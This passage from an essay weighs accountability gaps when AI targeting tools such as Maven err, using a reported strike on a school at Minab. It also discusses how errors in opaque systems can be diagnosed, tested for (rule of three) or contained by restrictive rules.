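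The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that courts do not punish soldiers for honest mistakes, so the absence of punishment for a machine's mistakes matters only if it leaves a larger accountability gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers that the comparison is hard to make, because armies publish no good figures on human error and because people and software now produce errors together. The Minab strike supports the second point. If Maven recommended the school because an analyst's entry was out of date, it makes little sense to count the strike as either a human error or a machine's. Heller is right that the gap is not new, as Kunduz shows, but that is a poor reason to tolerate it.

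### Learning from an error nobody can diagnose

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opacity makes it harder to find the root cause of a failure and perhaps harder to prevent the next one. This is partly true. KataGo's developers reduced the Go program's weakness to the ring attack before anyone understood the cause, but did not remove it.

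Diagnosing an error mainly reduces the testing needed to check the repair. If a system mislabels one building in 1,000 and nobody knows why, the developers might change the training data without knowing whether that will help. By the rule of three, they would then need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If they knew that the errors came from files more than five years old, they could collect a few hundred such files and test the repair on those.

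When investigators cannot find the cause, a force can restrict the system, for example by requiring a second source before any strike on a building in a town. Such rules are crude and will sometimes delay a lawful attack, but they also protect against causes nobody has thought of, which a precise repair does not.

The reported failure at Minab is much easier to learn from. Whatever part Maven played, American forces could search every target file for old entries and compare each building with a current image. They could have started by a week after the strike, when evidence of outdated intelligence had already emerged, according to the Egypt Independent report.
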